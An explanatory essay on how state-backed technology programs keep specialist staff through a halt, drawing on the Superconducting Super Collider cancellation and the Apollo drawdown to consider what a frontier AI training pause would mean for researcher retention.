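# Keeping researchers through a halt in a large state-backed technology program, and what it implies for a frontier AI pause

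## What does it take to keep a program's researchers through a halt?

Retaining staff through a halt means keeping a program's specialists available while their main work has stopped but may resume. Governments have faced this problem in particle physics, spaceflight and weapons research, usually after a legislature cut a budget or a project reached its goal. It now arises in AI policy because several proposals for reducing the risks of advanced AI would have developers temporarily stop training stronger models. No state-backed frontier AI program (one that trains the most capable models) has yet halted, so the evidence on how its researchers would behave comes from the older programs and from AI companies. One of these companies, Anthropic, moved staff to safety work in 2026.

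Written records do not fully capture tacit knowledge, the skill that people hold through practice, so a program that stops cannot archive it the way it can archive code or mothball buildings. In a large AI training run, this might be an engineer's sense of which sudden jumps in the model's error will pass on their own and which require rolling the run back a day. Colleagues mostly learn this skill by working beside someone who already has it. The program loses it when that person leaves, and probably also, more slowly, when the person stays but spends two years on something else.

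People disagree about how scarce this knowledge is. One commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum essay about pauses at companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), argued that experienced people are few only because few have ever had access to large computing clusters. The commenter thought tens of thousands of newcomers could learn the work, and that AI systems might eventually do it without them. That could well be right over a decade, but it is less helpful if the goal is to restart a program in eighteen months.

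### Four ways to stop

A halt, or pause, is a stop to the main work that is meant to be temporary or might prove to be. Staff can hope for a restart, though often without a date, and how much they believe in it will depend on who ordered the stop and what would end it. A cancellation is permanent, as when Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas, in 1993. After a cancellation, staff have no reason to wait except for severance pay or help finding their next job.

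In a drawdown, managers cut staff and budget over several years according to a plan, as NASA did with Apollo. Staff know roughly what is coming, but not whether they will keep their own jobs. In a funding freeze, payments stop suddenly and staff don't know for how long. They may leave even if the program's long-term future is secure, because they still have to pay rent.

Staff cannot always tell a halt from a cancellation. A halt with no stated end looks much like an unannounced cancellation, and the longer it lasts, the more staff will assume the program has been cancelled.

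### The choice each person faces

Over some period ahead, say two years, a researcher has reason to stay if

W + V + pR > O − C

W is current pay over the period, and V is what the interim work is worth to the researcher. The chance of a restart is p, and R is the value of being there when it happens. On the other side, O is the outside option, the best job the researcher could take elsewhere, counting pay, the work itself and the resources offered. C is the cost and disruption of moving, which might involve a house sale, a partner's job or a visa.

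Suppose, using invented figures in thousands of dollars, that two years' pay (W) is 600, the interim work is worth 100 and a restart would be worth 400, while the outside option is worth 1,000 and moving costs 100. The researcher then stays if 700 + 400p exceeds 900, which means the chance of a restart (p) must be above 50%. After a cancellation p is zero, and the program would need to offer another 200 in pay or better work. If the researcher expects to miss six months of pay in a freeze, W drops to 450 and p has to exceed 87.5%. A drawdown splits the staff, since p is close to one for those the plan keeps and close to zero for the rest.

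The usual remedies each affect a different term. A pay guarantee protects W by promising to keep paying staff for a stated time, whether or not the main work resumes. A retention bonus goes only to people who stay until a set date, so leaving early costs more. Reassignment moves staff to other work inside the program, which can raise or lower V. A noncompete clause lowers O by barring a person from joining a competitor for a time.

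A researcher's reasons to stay also depend on whether colleagues stay. Each departure makes a prompt restart a little less likely and the interim work a little duller, which gives those who remain less reason to stay. A few early departures by respected people could therefore do disproportionate damage.

Managers can foresee all this, and the forum essay argues that the prospect alone may keep a company from pausing. The researchers whom a pause would affect most tend to have high status and long service, and their inside knowledge would speed up a competitor. Leaders who expect many of them to leave have a strong incentive never to pause, and companies that do pause will lose people to those that don't. The argument seems sound, but it rests only on incentives, since the essay's writer professes to know "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs".

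The essay's remedies include early notice (perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause), a standing plan for who would do what, other projects, and paid leave that might last several years. In the discussion below it, one participant suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a project to join if the main work stops. Another thought this would be easier than it sounds, since software companies often reorganise and the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. The relatively small number of researchers would be the hard cases. A third pointed out that when companies pay staff partly in shares of future profits, those shares lose much of their value once capabilities work (making models more able) stops, so part of W disappears just when the company most needs people to stay.

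### What state money changes

A state-backed program, one that governments run or largely fund, mostly avoids that problem because it seldom pays its staff in shares. But this also means its staff have no shares that would regain their value if the program restarted.

Legislatures commonly fund state programs one year at a time, so a director who promises researchers two years of pay may need the legislature to deliver it. Civil servants and contractors' employees often work side by side under different rules on dismissal, unpaid leave and severance, so a halt can leave one group with a salary and the other without. Public pay scales also limit how closely managers can match outside offers. But a government can write a restart into law, find people posts in other agencies, or restrict where they go. One commenter on the forum essay expected governments to nationalise AI companies and forbid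 researchers to emigrate or work for anyone else, but also expected those governments to refuse to pause at all.

The Genesis Mission, a US Energy Department effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, illustrates the problem of yearly funding (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Its director, Darío Gil, calls it "a decade-long endeavor". Yet in late November 2026, Congress had passed no appropriation for the fiscal year already under way, and the department was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers had rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft capped Genesis work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Anyone deciding then whether to wait out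 a halt would have had a ten-year plan but only a few weeks of assured funding to rely on.

### State-backed frontier AI programs in December 2026

The Genesis Mission is a portfolio of scientific projects, not a single laboratory training a frontier AI model. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026) counted 297 projects in its first-year cohort. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contribute from outside, as part of the $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits that Wilkinson (2026) described in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*.

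Europe, South Korea and Japan have plans closer to the definition, though none of them yet has a model as capable as those of the leading American companies. On 2 December 2026 the Élysée announced the European Future AI Initiative in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland founded the joint laboratory with the European Commission, and it combines public computing capacity with private investment. The laboratory is a non-profit, and its private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as over €1 billion and the start of operations as the second quarter of 2027.

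South Korea plans to begin its project in 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of government equity, possibly in a special purpose company, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The government expects to spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 Nvidia processors and the remaining 800 billion on training data. Salaries, and any promise to keep paying them through a halt, would apparently have to come from the matching funds that participating companies must contribute, though the structure is not final.

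Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a consortium led by SoftBank, with 387.3 billion yen in the first year and further funding that depends on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*). A program that stops its main work will miss its development targets, so a voluntary pause could lead to a funding freeze unless the ministry made an exception.

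The research organisation at Noetra, the consortium's company, centres on engineers seconded from member companies such as Sony and NEC, from a national research institute and from other participants, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). Many of them presumably have a home employer to return to, so a halt would be easier on them than on people the program hired directly, but they might also leave sooner.

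### Counting who is left

The retention rate is the share of the staff present at the start of a halt who are still there at a given later date. If a constant share h of the remaining staff leaves each month, the retention rate after t months is (1 − h)^t. Small differences in h compound:

| Monthly departure rate | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
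| 2% | 89% | 78% | 62% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 29% |

These figures, like the others below, are illustrative and do not come from any program, but they suggest that the length of a halt matters a great deal. Even if a program loses 5% of its people each month, it still has about three quarters of them after half a year. After two years it would have less than a third, and restarting would be closer to founding a new organisation.

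A constant rate is a simplification, and the overall figure can hide the most important losses. In a program with 100 staff, 20 might be specialists whom every competitor wants. If the specialists leave at 10% a month and the other 80 at 1%, about 77 people remain after a year. A director could report that as a fair result, even though fewer than six of the 20 specialists are left.

Small teams are more fragile still. Suppose a restart needs five particular people, each with an 80% chance of staying. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. Raising that to 80% would require each person to be about 96% likely to stay. In practice, colleagues influence each other's decisions, which makes it more likely that all five stay, but also that several leave at once. A program can either spend heavily on keeping these few people or train a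 second person for each job before the halt begins.

### Where the leavers go

A retention rate counts all departures the same way, but where researchers go matters a great deal to a government. When a researcher leaves the field altogether, for finance, teaching or retirement, the program loses the skill but no competitor gains it. If the halt was meant to slow the development of dangerous AI, this kind of departure does not undermine that purpose.

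Losing a researcher to a domestic rival is worse for the program, though the country keeps the expertise and its courts and regulators still have authority over the new employer. The harm depends largely on whether the rival has stopped too. In a coordinated halt, the main rivals also stop, so they have no capabilities research for a newcomer to join, and researchers have less to gain by leaving. In a unilateral halt, only one program stops, and the forum essay's worry applies in full, because each researcher who moves helps another laboratory towards the level of capability that led the first one to stop.

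A researcher who joins a foreign rival takes their skills out of the state's reach. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats competition between the United States and China as the main setting for these concerns. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, regardless of what the technology can actually do. If so, a famous researcher's move abroad could alarm a government more than that person's knowledge warrants, and make it less willing to continue a halt.

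The line between domestic and foreign is not always clear. For a laboratory with seven founding countries, a researcher's move from Paris to a company in Helsinki is presumably domestic. A move to an American company's Paris office is harder to classify, and the researcher would not have to move home to make it.

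## What happened to the people who worked on the Superconducting Super Collider?

The Superconducting Super Collider was an accelerator meant to collide protons at far higher energies than any earlier machine. Two beams would have traveled in opposite directions around a 54-mile underground ring near Waxahachie, Texas, and physicists would have searched the collisions for new particles such as the Higgs boson. President Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987. Its estimated cost then rose from $4.4 billion to about $11 billion, and most of the foreign money its planners had counted on never came.

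By 1993 many members of the House wanted to show voters that they could cut spending. 81 of the 113 first-term members who voted opposed the collider, according to *Looking Back* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The House voted 282 to 143 to reject a bill with full funding, The Scientist's *Notebook* reported, and on 21 October negotiators from both chambers agreed to end the project. It was about a fifth complete and had cost about $2 billion. "The SSC as we know it is dead. It cannot be revived," said Senator Bennett Johnston, its main defender in Congress, in AIP's *It's Over* (1993).

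### The workforce in October 1993

Published counts of the staff range from about 2,000 to 2,600, largely because some include people at outside factories. The Christian Science Monitor's *Picking Up the Pieces Of the Super Collider* gave 2,100 employees and a monthly payroll of over $12 million. *Super Collider closing forces scientists to discover new jobs in private sector* (1994), an Associated Press story in The Battalion, a Texas student newspaper, put the October total at 2,250. The largest figure, 2,595, comes from *Federal Research* (1994) by GAO, Congress's auditors, and covers everyone eligible for severance. Universities Research Association, the consortium that ran the laboratory, employed 1,241 of them, and four on-site subcontractors employed 939. The other 415 worked in three other companies' magnet factories.

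Physicists were a small minority. Physics Today's *Waxahachie Site Finds No Takers as SSC Physicists Move On* (1995) counted 190 with PhDs, about one in twelve of the October staff. The rest were mostly engineers, technicians and support staff.

Many other physicists worked on the project while a university or national laboratory paid them, as Physics Today's *After Agonizing Death in the Family, Particle Physics Faces Grim Future* (1994) noted, and they kept those jobs when the collider was cancelled. Hsu's *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* described one such group at Harvard, made up of three physicists, four engineers and a large technical crew. Harvard lost about half a million dollars in funding. Most of its professors could turn to other projects, but two of the engineers lost their jobs.

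People who had moved to Texas were more exposed to the cancellation. Jim Siegrist had given up a professorship at Berkeley two years earlier. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Costly Monument to ‘Big Science’ Difficulties* (1993), he said he knew Congress voted on the funding every year but had thought it implausible that it would go back on its 1990 commitment to build. Candy and Will Robinson, a software engineer and an electrical engineer, had each left Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, after more than 12 years there.

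### Closing down

Congress gave the Department of Energy $640 million to be spent only on an orderly termination of the project. The law, reproduced in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993), allowed up to 90 days' pay from the date of notice, plus reasonable relocation expenses, for people who lost their jobs through the closure. The payroll was $12 million a month, so $640 million would have covered it for more than four years. Much of the money was needed for other costs, including an estimated $173 million to close the subcontracts, but a shortage of money was clearly not the only reason the staff had to go, because Congress had also decided there was no work to keep them for.

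For the first few weeks most people stayed on the payroll with little to do. Kenneth Hess, an electrical engineer, told The Christian Science Monitor that he and his colleagues had time for an extra hand of bridge at lunch and now had to start archiving their records and drawings. Supporters in Congress talked of mothballing the site until an international consortium could revive it, and some of the laboratory's scientists hoped to find $2 billion to finish its four smaller accelerators.

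The laboratory's director, Roy Schwitters, resigned on 5 November. The consortium then asked John Peoples, who already ran the Fermilab accelerator laboratory near Chicago, to manage the closure as well. On 17 November the Department of Energy formally notified the consortium that the project was over, according to its *FY 1995 Congressional Budget Request*. Later that month the department announced severance terms of 60 days' pay, a $15,000 "dislocation allowance" and continued life and health insurance. It extended them to the magnet factories in January. The package would cost about $78 million, or $30,000 a person.

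Physics Today reported that the laboratory sent termination notices to nearly 2,000 people between Thanksgiving and Christmas. The first formal layoffs came on 24 January 1994, with two more waves due in February and March. Managers expected 963 people to remain at the end of March, about 43% of the October staff. This retention rate is weak evidence of how willing people were to wait, because most of those who left had no choice.

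Some employees left before they were laid off. Doug Kreitz, the personnel director, told The Battalion that voluntary resignations were rising and that he expected more departures than planned. The law reserved termination pay for people who lost their jobs through the closure, so anyone who resigned first apparently gave up at least two months' salary. Computer scientist Dave Lambert started at a division of Schlumberger, a former employer, the week before the first layoffs.

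The department also paid for job-placement help, but it is hard to judge how well this worked. Buck Jordan, who had headed its outplacement centre, recalled in The Seattle Times' *Physics Project Never Materialized* (1999) that many scientists left vowing never to join a US government project again. This is one man's memory from six years later, but if he was right, the cancellation also made it harder for the government to recruit for later projects.

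A shrinking group stayed to close the site. Thomas Kirk, who had led one of the detector teams, served as deputy director for the closure, according to Raddick in *APS News*. John McGill, an accelerator physicist, spent a year running the computing department, mostly collecting the machines and shutting them down. The Energy Department's own staff on the project fell from 73 full-time posts in fiscal 1994 to 56 in fiscal 1995, and the department's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* lists 19 for fiscal 1996. None of these people could expect a restart, but a salary and a definite task were apparently enough to keep them for a while, at least if they had not yet found something better.

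### Where the physicists went

In mid-June 1995, 20 months after the vote, the last of the 190 left for a new job. By then many had left physics. Physics Today cited an October 1994 estimate in *Science* that about half had found work outside the field. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013) still used the same figure, which it described as the result of a survey, so there may never have been a later count. Only a year after the cancellation, when the estimate was published, some physicists had yet to settle, and a few of those who left may have returned since.

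The field had few other jobs for them. Peoples said Fermilab would hire 18 of the collider laboratory's 150 high-energy physicists, although 120 people at Fermilab were about to retire or leave for other reasons.

Physics Today described several individual careers. Fred Gilman, the laboratory's deputy director, stayed almost to the end and then took a named chair in theoretical physics at Carnegie Mellon University. Jim Dunlea, who had worked on one of the detectors with funding through the University of Rochester, saw little future in high-energy physics after the cancellation. He struggled to make people understand his skills until he found a consulting firm whose president had been a physicist. The firm had him working at Fidelity Investments in Boston from February 1994.

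George Yost had been a leader of the same detector project, but he spent his last months in Texas helping to manage the laboratory's library, until his job ended in April 1995. He taught himself Visual Basic, a programming language, and planned to live on contract work while he looked for a permanent post in physics. Seniority did not guarantee an easy move to another job, and it probably mattered less than whether an employer could recognise what a person knew. McGill had calls from companies interested in his experience with client-server computing, which he had picked up on the side.

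Many of those who moved also sold their houses at a loss because so many people were selling at the same time, Scientific American reported. The article also reported that the American Physical Society's division of beam physics, the specialism closest to accelerator building, had 361 fewer members in 2013 than in 1993, and that its share of the society's membership fell from 3.4% to 2.3%. The drop is consistent with a lasting loss of people who knew how to build such machines, though other changes in accelerator physics over those 20 years could also explain it.

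### Why the reuse plans held nobody

The law required the Energy Department to get as much value as it could from what the project had already built, and for a while it seemed that a new institution at the site might employ some of the staff. A National Research Council panel saw early on that this depended on keeping people, and called the skilled staff the "most rapidly wasting asset" at the site, according to AIP's *National Research Council Panel Makes Recommendations Regarding SSC* (1994). The panel wanted to retain 100 key scientists and engineers, with supporting staff, for $20–30 million a year to maintain the facilities and work out what to do with them. It put this window at "a few months".

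In April 1994 GAO found that the department had $735 million available and expected to spend $568 million. The remaining $167 million would have been enough to fund the panel's group for more than five years, but the department could use termination funds only to collect and evaluate proposals, and would need a new appropriation to run anything. GAO advised Congress that it was too early to provide one, since nobody had yet chosen a use for the site. The advice was cautious, but it meant that the staff would have to wait for a plan while the layoffs moved much faster than the planning.

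The department was supposed to send Congress its recommendations by July 1994, three months after the third wave of layoffs, but it postponed the report until May 1995. It had received about 80 ideas by March 1994, and a Texas advisory panel picked three: a superconductivity centre, a regional computing centre, and a facility for cancer treatment and research on medical isotopes. The superconductivity centre alone would have cost $20–40 million a year to operate.

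In the autumn of 1994 the Department of Energy reviewed nine proposals. The department reported that reviewers generally thought the proposed uses were beneficial and feasible, but it did not plan to ask Congress to fund them. It noted in its review that the proposals had no funding or infrastructure, and that a stable future would depend on financial support from Texas.

The medical centre got furthest. The department and the state had set aside $65 million of termination money to build it, and many Texans still expected it to go ahead in the spring of 1995. At the end of May the state legislature refused to pay its operating costs and ordered the sale of the state's assets at the site. Nearly all the physicists had left by then, so the centre could have kept hardly any of them. Few would probably have wanted to work there anyway. A cancer clinic might have suited some accelerator specialists,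 and a superconductivity centre would have suited the magnet engineers, but neither offered much to physicists who had moved to Texas to look for the Higgs boson.

The department gave about $2 million worth of the laboratory's furniture, office equipment and portable buildings to a Texas education program. The Seattle Times reported that by 1999 the main magnet building was a refrigeration factory and a medical isotope company had bought the linear accelerator. Ten years later, part of the property was still for sale at $20 million, according to Physics Today's *What’s left of the Superconducting Super Collider?* (2009).

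### CERN as rival and refuge

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had been planning a rival proton collider, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), while the Americans were building theirs. The LHC would reach only about a third of the Super Collider's energy, so a finished machine in Texas would have overshadowed it. *The Superconducting Super Collider* (Thomas, 2025) summarises an interview in which Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of CERN, recalled how the American project's changing fortunes had influenced decisions about the LHC.

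After the cancellation, American physicists turned to the LHC almost at once. Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard theorist, told Hsu that it might be "the only game in town". But in early 1994 CERN's member states had not yet approved the LHC. George Brandenburg, who directed Harvard's high-energy physics laboratory, said the Europeans were already far along in deciding who would build what, which left limited room for newcomers. His colleague Gary Feldman thought the United States would have to contribute about $400 million, and was not sure the government would pay.

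When the Super Collider project ended, Anthony Mann's group at Tufts University was two and a half weeks from mass-producing parts for one of its detectors. Mann did not want to travel constantly to and from Europe to work on the best experiment in his field, so he planned to move into other areas, such as neutrino astrophysics, even though he thought they were less likely to produce a breakthrough.

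The official route to the LHC took four years to open. Physics Today lists a January 1998 report on a US agreement to collaborate on the project. The Texas laboratory's physicists had needed to find other work long before then, so physicists backed by an American university or national laboratory were probably best placed to benefit.

Murdock Gilchriese left Cornell for the Super Collider's design group and later led its research division (Zierler, 2021, *Murdock (Gil) Gilchriese*). He moved to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in 1990 and worked on one of the collider's planned detectors. He then joined ATLAS, one of the two LHC experiments that found the Higgs boson in 2012, while remaining on Berkeley's staff. A foreign project gained his skills while an American laboratory kept him as an employee. Such an arrangement is harder to imagine between competing AI laboratories that keep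 their methods secret.

### A cancellation in a field with few employers

The Super Collider is an imperfect guide to a frontier AI pause for two reasons. Its staff had no restart to wait for, so their departures cannot show how many people would wait through a pause on full pay. Also, no richer rival was trying to hire them. Fermilab had room for 18 and the LHC did not exist yet, whereas AI researchers could choose among several well-funded companies. If CERN had been hiring in large numbers in 1993, more physicists would probably have gone there and fewer into finance. The estimate that half left the field therefore partly reflects the shortage of physics jobs.

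The failure to keep a core team seems more relevant to an AI pause, because a government that halts an AI program could make the same mistake of letting people go while it decides what it wants them to do. The National Research Council panel's proposal was cheap compared with the closure, but it needed a decision within months, and the department was working to a timetable of a year or more.

The period just before the cancellation resembles a halt more closely than anything that came after it. The House first voted to cancel the collider in the summer of 1992. The Senate saved it, but with $100 million less than the project had requested, and for more than a year the staff did not know whether their jobs would last. Lambert told The Battalion that his family could not decide whether to add on to their house, and that he would not have minded going into "suspended animation" until the government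 decided. Henry Lubatti, a physicist who had moved from Seattle, thought that people's commitment made them "hang on 'til the end".

It is hard to know how typical he was without a headcount for those months. Kirk later complained that second-level managers had turned over too often, but he blamed poor management rather than the votes in Congress. Will Robinson compared the job to "working on the Titanic". The Robinsons had prepared financially for a cancellation and were still there when it came.

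## How did the Apollo workforce shrink, and whom did NASA keep?

NASA's Apollo program landed astronauts on the Moon six times between July 1969 and December 1972. Job losses began around 1966, three years before the first landing, because the people who designed and built the rockets did most of their work before anyone flew to the Moon. The losses continued well into the 1970s.

At the peak, about 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities worked on the agency's projects, according to *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a volume of recollections by the program's leaders. By 1974 the total was 126,000, or 29% of the peak. Most of the decline came before 1970. In April 1968, NZPA-Reuter's *American Space Programme Diminishes* put the total below 300,000 and falling by 4,000 a month. According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions,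 an estimated 190,000 were left by January 1970, and NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, announced that the agency and its contractors would have to lay off about 50,000 of them.

NASA's civil service shrank much more slowly than the workforce as a whole. Gawdiak and Fedor (1994), in *NASA Historical Data Book*, counted over 36,000 civil servants in 1967, 33,929 in 1969 and 23,779 in 1978. That is an average decline of about 0.3% a month over the eleven years, compared with a little over 1% a month for the whole workforce between its peak and 1974. Both rates are net of hiring, so neither shows how many people left.

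This difference was partly deliberate. Contractors' staff had grown from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. *Moonport*, a history of Apollo's launch facilities, says NASA gave so much of the work to companies partly to avoid a surplus of civil servants when the program ended. When the cuts came, headquarters ordered its centres to reduce support contractors at least twice as fast as government employees (Levine, 1982, *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*).

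Job losses were heaviest where companies had developed the rockets. Rocketdyne, which built engines for the Saturn rockets, went from 20,000 employees to 11,500 in four years. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, had led the development of the Saturns. Its main Huntsville contractors lost more than 90% of their local staff in four years, according to *Between a Rocket and a Hard Place*, a chapter of the centre's official history.

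| Group | Earlier count | Later count | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All NASA work, including industry and universities | 433,000 (peak) | 126,000 (1974) | 29% |
| NASA civil servants | 36,000 (1967) | 23,779 (1978) | 66% |
| Marshall civil servants | 7,272 (1967) | 4,100 (1975) | 56% |
| Marshall's main contractors in Huntsville | 9,785 (fiscal 1965) | 920 (fiscal 1974) | 9% |
| Rocketdyne | 20,000 (1964) | 11,500 (1968) | 58% |
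| Aerojet-General | 34,000 (1963) | 18,400 (1968) | 54% |
| Michoud rocket assembly plant, New Orleans | 13,000 (1966) | 7,000 (1968) | 54% |

The company totals include military and other work, so Apollo does not explain all of their decline.

### Kennedy Space Center and the limits of attrition

Kennedy Space Center in Florida, which assembled and launched the rockets, had 26,000 workers at its peak in 1968. On 30 April 1969, less than three months before the first Moon landing, its director, Kurt Debus, told local leaders that a smaller budget would slow Apollo from five launches a year to three. He said the workforce would fall from 23,500 to 18,500 by the end of June 1970, and the centre would drop from three shifts to two and return to a five-day week.

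Debus thought most of this cut of about 20% could come from attrition. Turnover averaged 14% a year at the contractors responsible for the rocket stages and reached 25% at some support contractors. He also expected many people to see the first landing as a natural time to leave.

About 20,600 of the 23,500 worked for contractors. At those rates, between 3,400 and 6,000 of them would have left over the fourteen months. Leaving their jobs unfilled could have cut the workforce by 5,000, but only if turnover was near the top of that range. By mid-1970 the workforce had fallen to 16,235, a loss of more than 7,200. Either contractors laid off well over a thousand people or far more people than usual resigned, and probably both happened. The number working on Apollo launches had fallen by half from its 1968 high of 17,000.

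Over the same fiscal year, Kennedy's civil service workforce fell from 2,920 to 2,880. About 99% of the government jobs survived, compared with roughly 65% of the contractor jobs. NASA later cut civil servants too, to 2,425 by the end of the program.

Some of the workers who left Kennedy stayed with the same employer. *Moonport* credits the contractors with a strong effort to relocate their people, and local unemployment never rose above 6.5%, although the space program had supplied over 40% of the county's jobs. The companies retained these workers, but whether NASA did depended on where they went next. A launch technician whom Boeing moved to an aircraft plant was no more available to NASA than one who had resigned.

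Those who stayed had less to do, as the time between launches stretched to eight months. Managers worried about morale, so they tried to keep everyone busy and encouraged astronauts to visit the assembly building and the launch pad. At the end of the Space Shuttle program, by contrast, contractors paid people bonuses to stay. *Moonport* concludes that Apollo morale never became a serious problem and credits good leadership and personal pride. That is probably how the managers saw it, but the remaining launches did go ahead.

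### Layoff rules and the loss of younger engineers

Marshall had to cut staff earlier than the other large centres. Its director, Wernher von Braun, learned on 9 November 1967, the day the first Saturn V flew, that he would have to eliminate 700 positions.

Federal rules required managers to dismiss the newest employees first and gave military veterans extra protection. An employee whose job was cut could take a more junior colleague's post, which personnel officers called "bumping". One dismissal usually set off three or four job changes, and some supervisors ended up working beside people they had supervised. A former NASA official told Levine that Marshall ran computer models of these job changes, hoping to reach its target while losing the people it considered least qualified.

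A union and six employees soon sued over the plan, arguing that Marshall could not dismiss civil servants while contractors did the same work. A judge halted the layoffs two days before they were due to start. After a settlement, Marshall withdrew all but 147 of its 1,120 notices of dismissal, demotion or reassignment, and in the end it dismissed 57 people.

By May 1968, the Marshall centre had lost 787 employees, many through retirement or transfer. It had not forced out any scientists or engineers, but 145 of them left during the four-month layoff process, more than twice the usual number, and 113 of those were under 40. Marshall later estimated that it had missed its intended mix of skills by 47%.

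This is some of the best evidence from Apollo on voluntary departures, because these people still had paid jobs. The rules made younger staff the most likely to lose their jobs in any later round of cuts, and many of them apparently left before that could happen. Levine suggests another reason for leaving: the Army's arsenal nearby in Huntsville had openings. The two reasons are compatible, since an engineer who felt insecure could change jobs without moving.

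A shortage of recruits widened the age gap. In fiscal 1968 Marshall replaced only one in fourteen of the people who left, and NASA as a whole replaced about half. The agency hired 925 college students in fiscal 1966 but fewer than 200 four years later. After Marshall's fourth round of layoffs, in June 1972, the average age there was three years higher than before the first. The hiring freeze, rather than the layoff rules, could account for the whole increase. A workforce that neither hired nor lost anyone would have aged by more than four years in that time, and retirements would have lowered the average.

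Experience did not always protect people either. Most of the German engineers who had come to the United States with von Braun after the war had no American military service. Seven of them lost their jobs in 1970, and others accepted demotions of several grades.

### Work to hold people until the next project

NASA hoped to keep its teams together mainly by starting new projects as Apollo finished. The largest was the Apollo Applications Program, which used Apollo hardware for other missions and eventually became Skylab, a laboratory in Earth orbit. When the program began in late 1965, Marshall expected it to bring 1,500 to 2,000 new jobs.

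Congress cut the programs that could have followed Apollo before it made large cuts to Apollo itself. For fiscal 1968 it reduced Apollo Applications from the $454.7 million requested to $253 million and dropped Voyager, a planned series of Mars probes, while Apollo lost less than 2%. The next year Apollo Applications received $150 million of the $439.6 million requested, according to *Moonport*. Protecting Apollo made sense if the aim was to reach the Moon on time, but the cuts elsewhere left people who had finished their part of Apollo with much less to move on to.

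NASA funded research at several companies to hold talented people until new projects arrived. Some engineers at Northrop complained of having little to do except these "paper studies". Aerojet moved about 50 propellant chemists to water purification, where they became known as "retreads". Some of its specialised physicists had to choose between a large pay cut and leaving, which would have cost them their seniority and benefits. The marketing director of Hughes Aircraft asked NZPA-Reuter, "How long can a man hold his breath?" None of these companies seems to have reported how many people its stopgap work kept, so it is hard to say whether the studies were worth the money.

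NASA could also make the existing work last longer. The schedule published just before the first landing called for a launch every eleven weeks, but officials then chose intervals of four to five months. Lunar scientists had asked for more time between flights, and George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight at headquarters, also cited the need to keep the workload at the launch site steady. In January 1970 NASA cancelled Apollo 20 and gave its rocket to Skylab. This gave launch crews another mission to prepare for, but it didn't help the factories, because NASA suspended Saturn V production at the same time. Paine's plan did include starting work on a reusable spacecraft, which became the Space Shuttle.

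In late 1968, von Braun set up an office at Marshall to find new work, and called its head, William Lucas, his "vice president for sales". The office identified skills the centre could offer outside rocketry and sought customers, including astronomers who doubted that Marshall could do science. In time it brought in work on space telescopes, the Shuttle, solar energy and coal mining. NASA considered closing Marshall in 1975 and again in 1977. Lucas, by then its director, believed that only this diversification had saved it. He was judging his own work, but the 1975 review also concluded that too many current programs depended on the centre for NASA to close it.

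Diversification did less to hold the old team together. By 1978 Marshall had 3,760 civil servants, less than half its peak, and had stopped building major hardware itself. Engineers who had worked directly on rockets now mostly supervised contractors, and at least one senior manager retired early because he did not want to spend his time on paperwork. The weapons laboratories later also struggled to find substitute work that their specialists would accept.

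Managers also tried smaller measures. In 1970 Marshall divided similar jobs into more categories, which let managers choose whom to dismiss despite the seniority rules but exposed the centre to legal challenges. In 1971 it saved the posts of 42 experienced technical staff by promising to make equivalent cuts through later attrition. NASA also tried cutting more staff than required so that it could hire young people into the vacancies, but this failed when the next round of cuts eliminated the vacancies.

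### What the losses cost later

The Shuttle first flew in 1981, almost six years after the last Apollo spacecraft. If the drawdown had left NASA unable to recruit, a shortage should have appeared around then, but the staffing figures show no obvious sign of one. According to NASA's data book for fiscal 1979 to 1988, the agency hired about 15,600 permanent civil servants in those years, while about 16,900 left. The number of scientists and engineers rose slightly, and contractor staff grew by 47%. But these totals don't distinguish recruits who had worked on Apollo from those who hadn't, or measure how good the recruits were.

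The workforce's average age also stopped rising and stayed about level over the decade. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *NASA Personnel* (1991) that about 5% of NASA's scientists and engineers were leaving each year and that 11.1% could already retire. It judged that retirements were unlikely to cause shortages in the 1990s.

A steady average age can hide a missing generation, since a workforce of 30-year-olds and 55-year-olds may have the same average as one spread evenly between those ages. James Jennings, Kennedy's acting deputy director, feared a repeat of the gap that had opened between Apollo and the Shuttle, according to Government Executive's *The Final Frontier*, written in 1997 during another round of cuts. Kennedy had lost 5% of its civil servants in 1996, more than three times the normal rate, and 65% of those who left were 40 or younger with under ten years' service. Jennings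 said those leaving were unsure what work would be left. The resemblance to Marshall in 1968 suggests that threatened cuts tend to push out younger engineers first.

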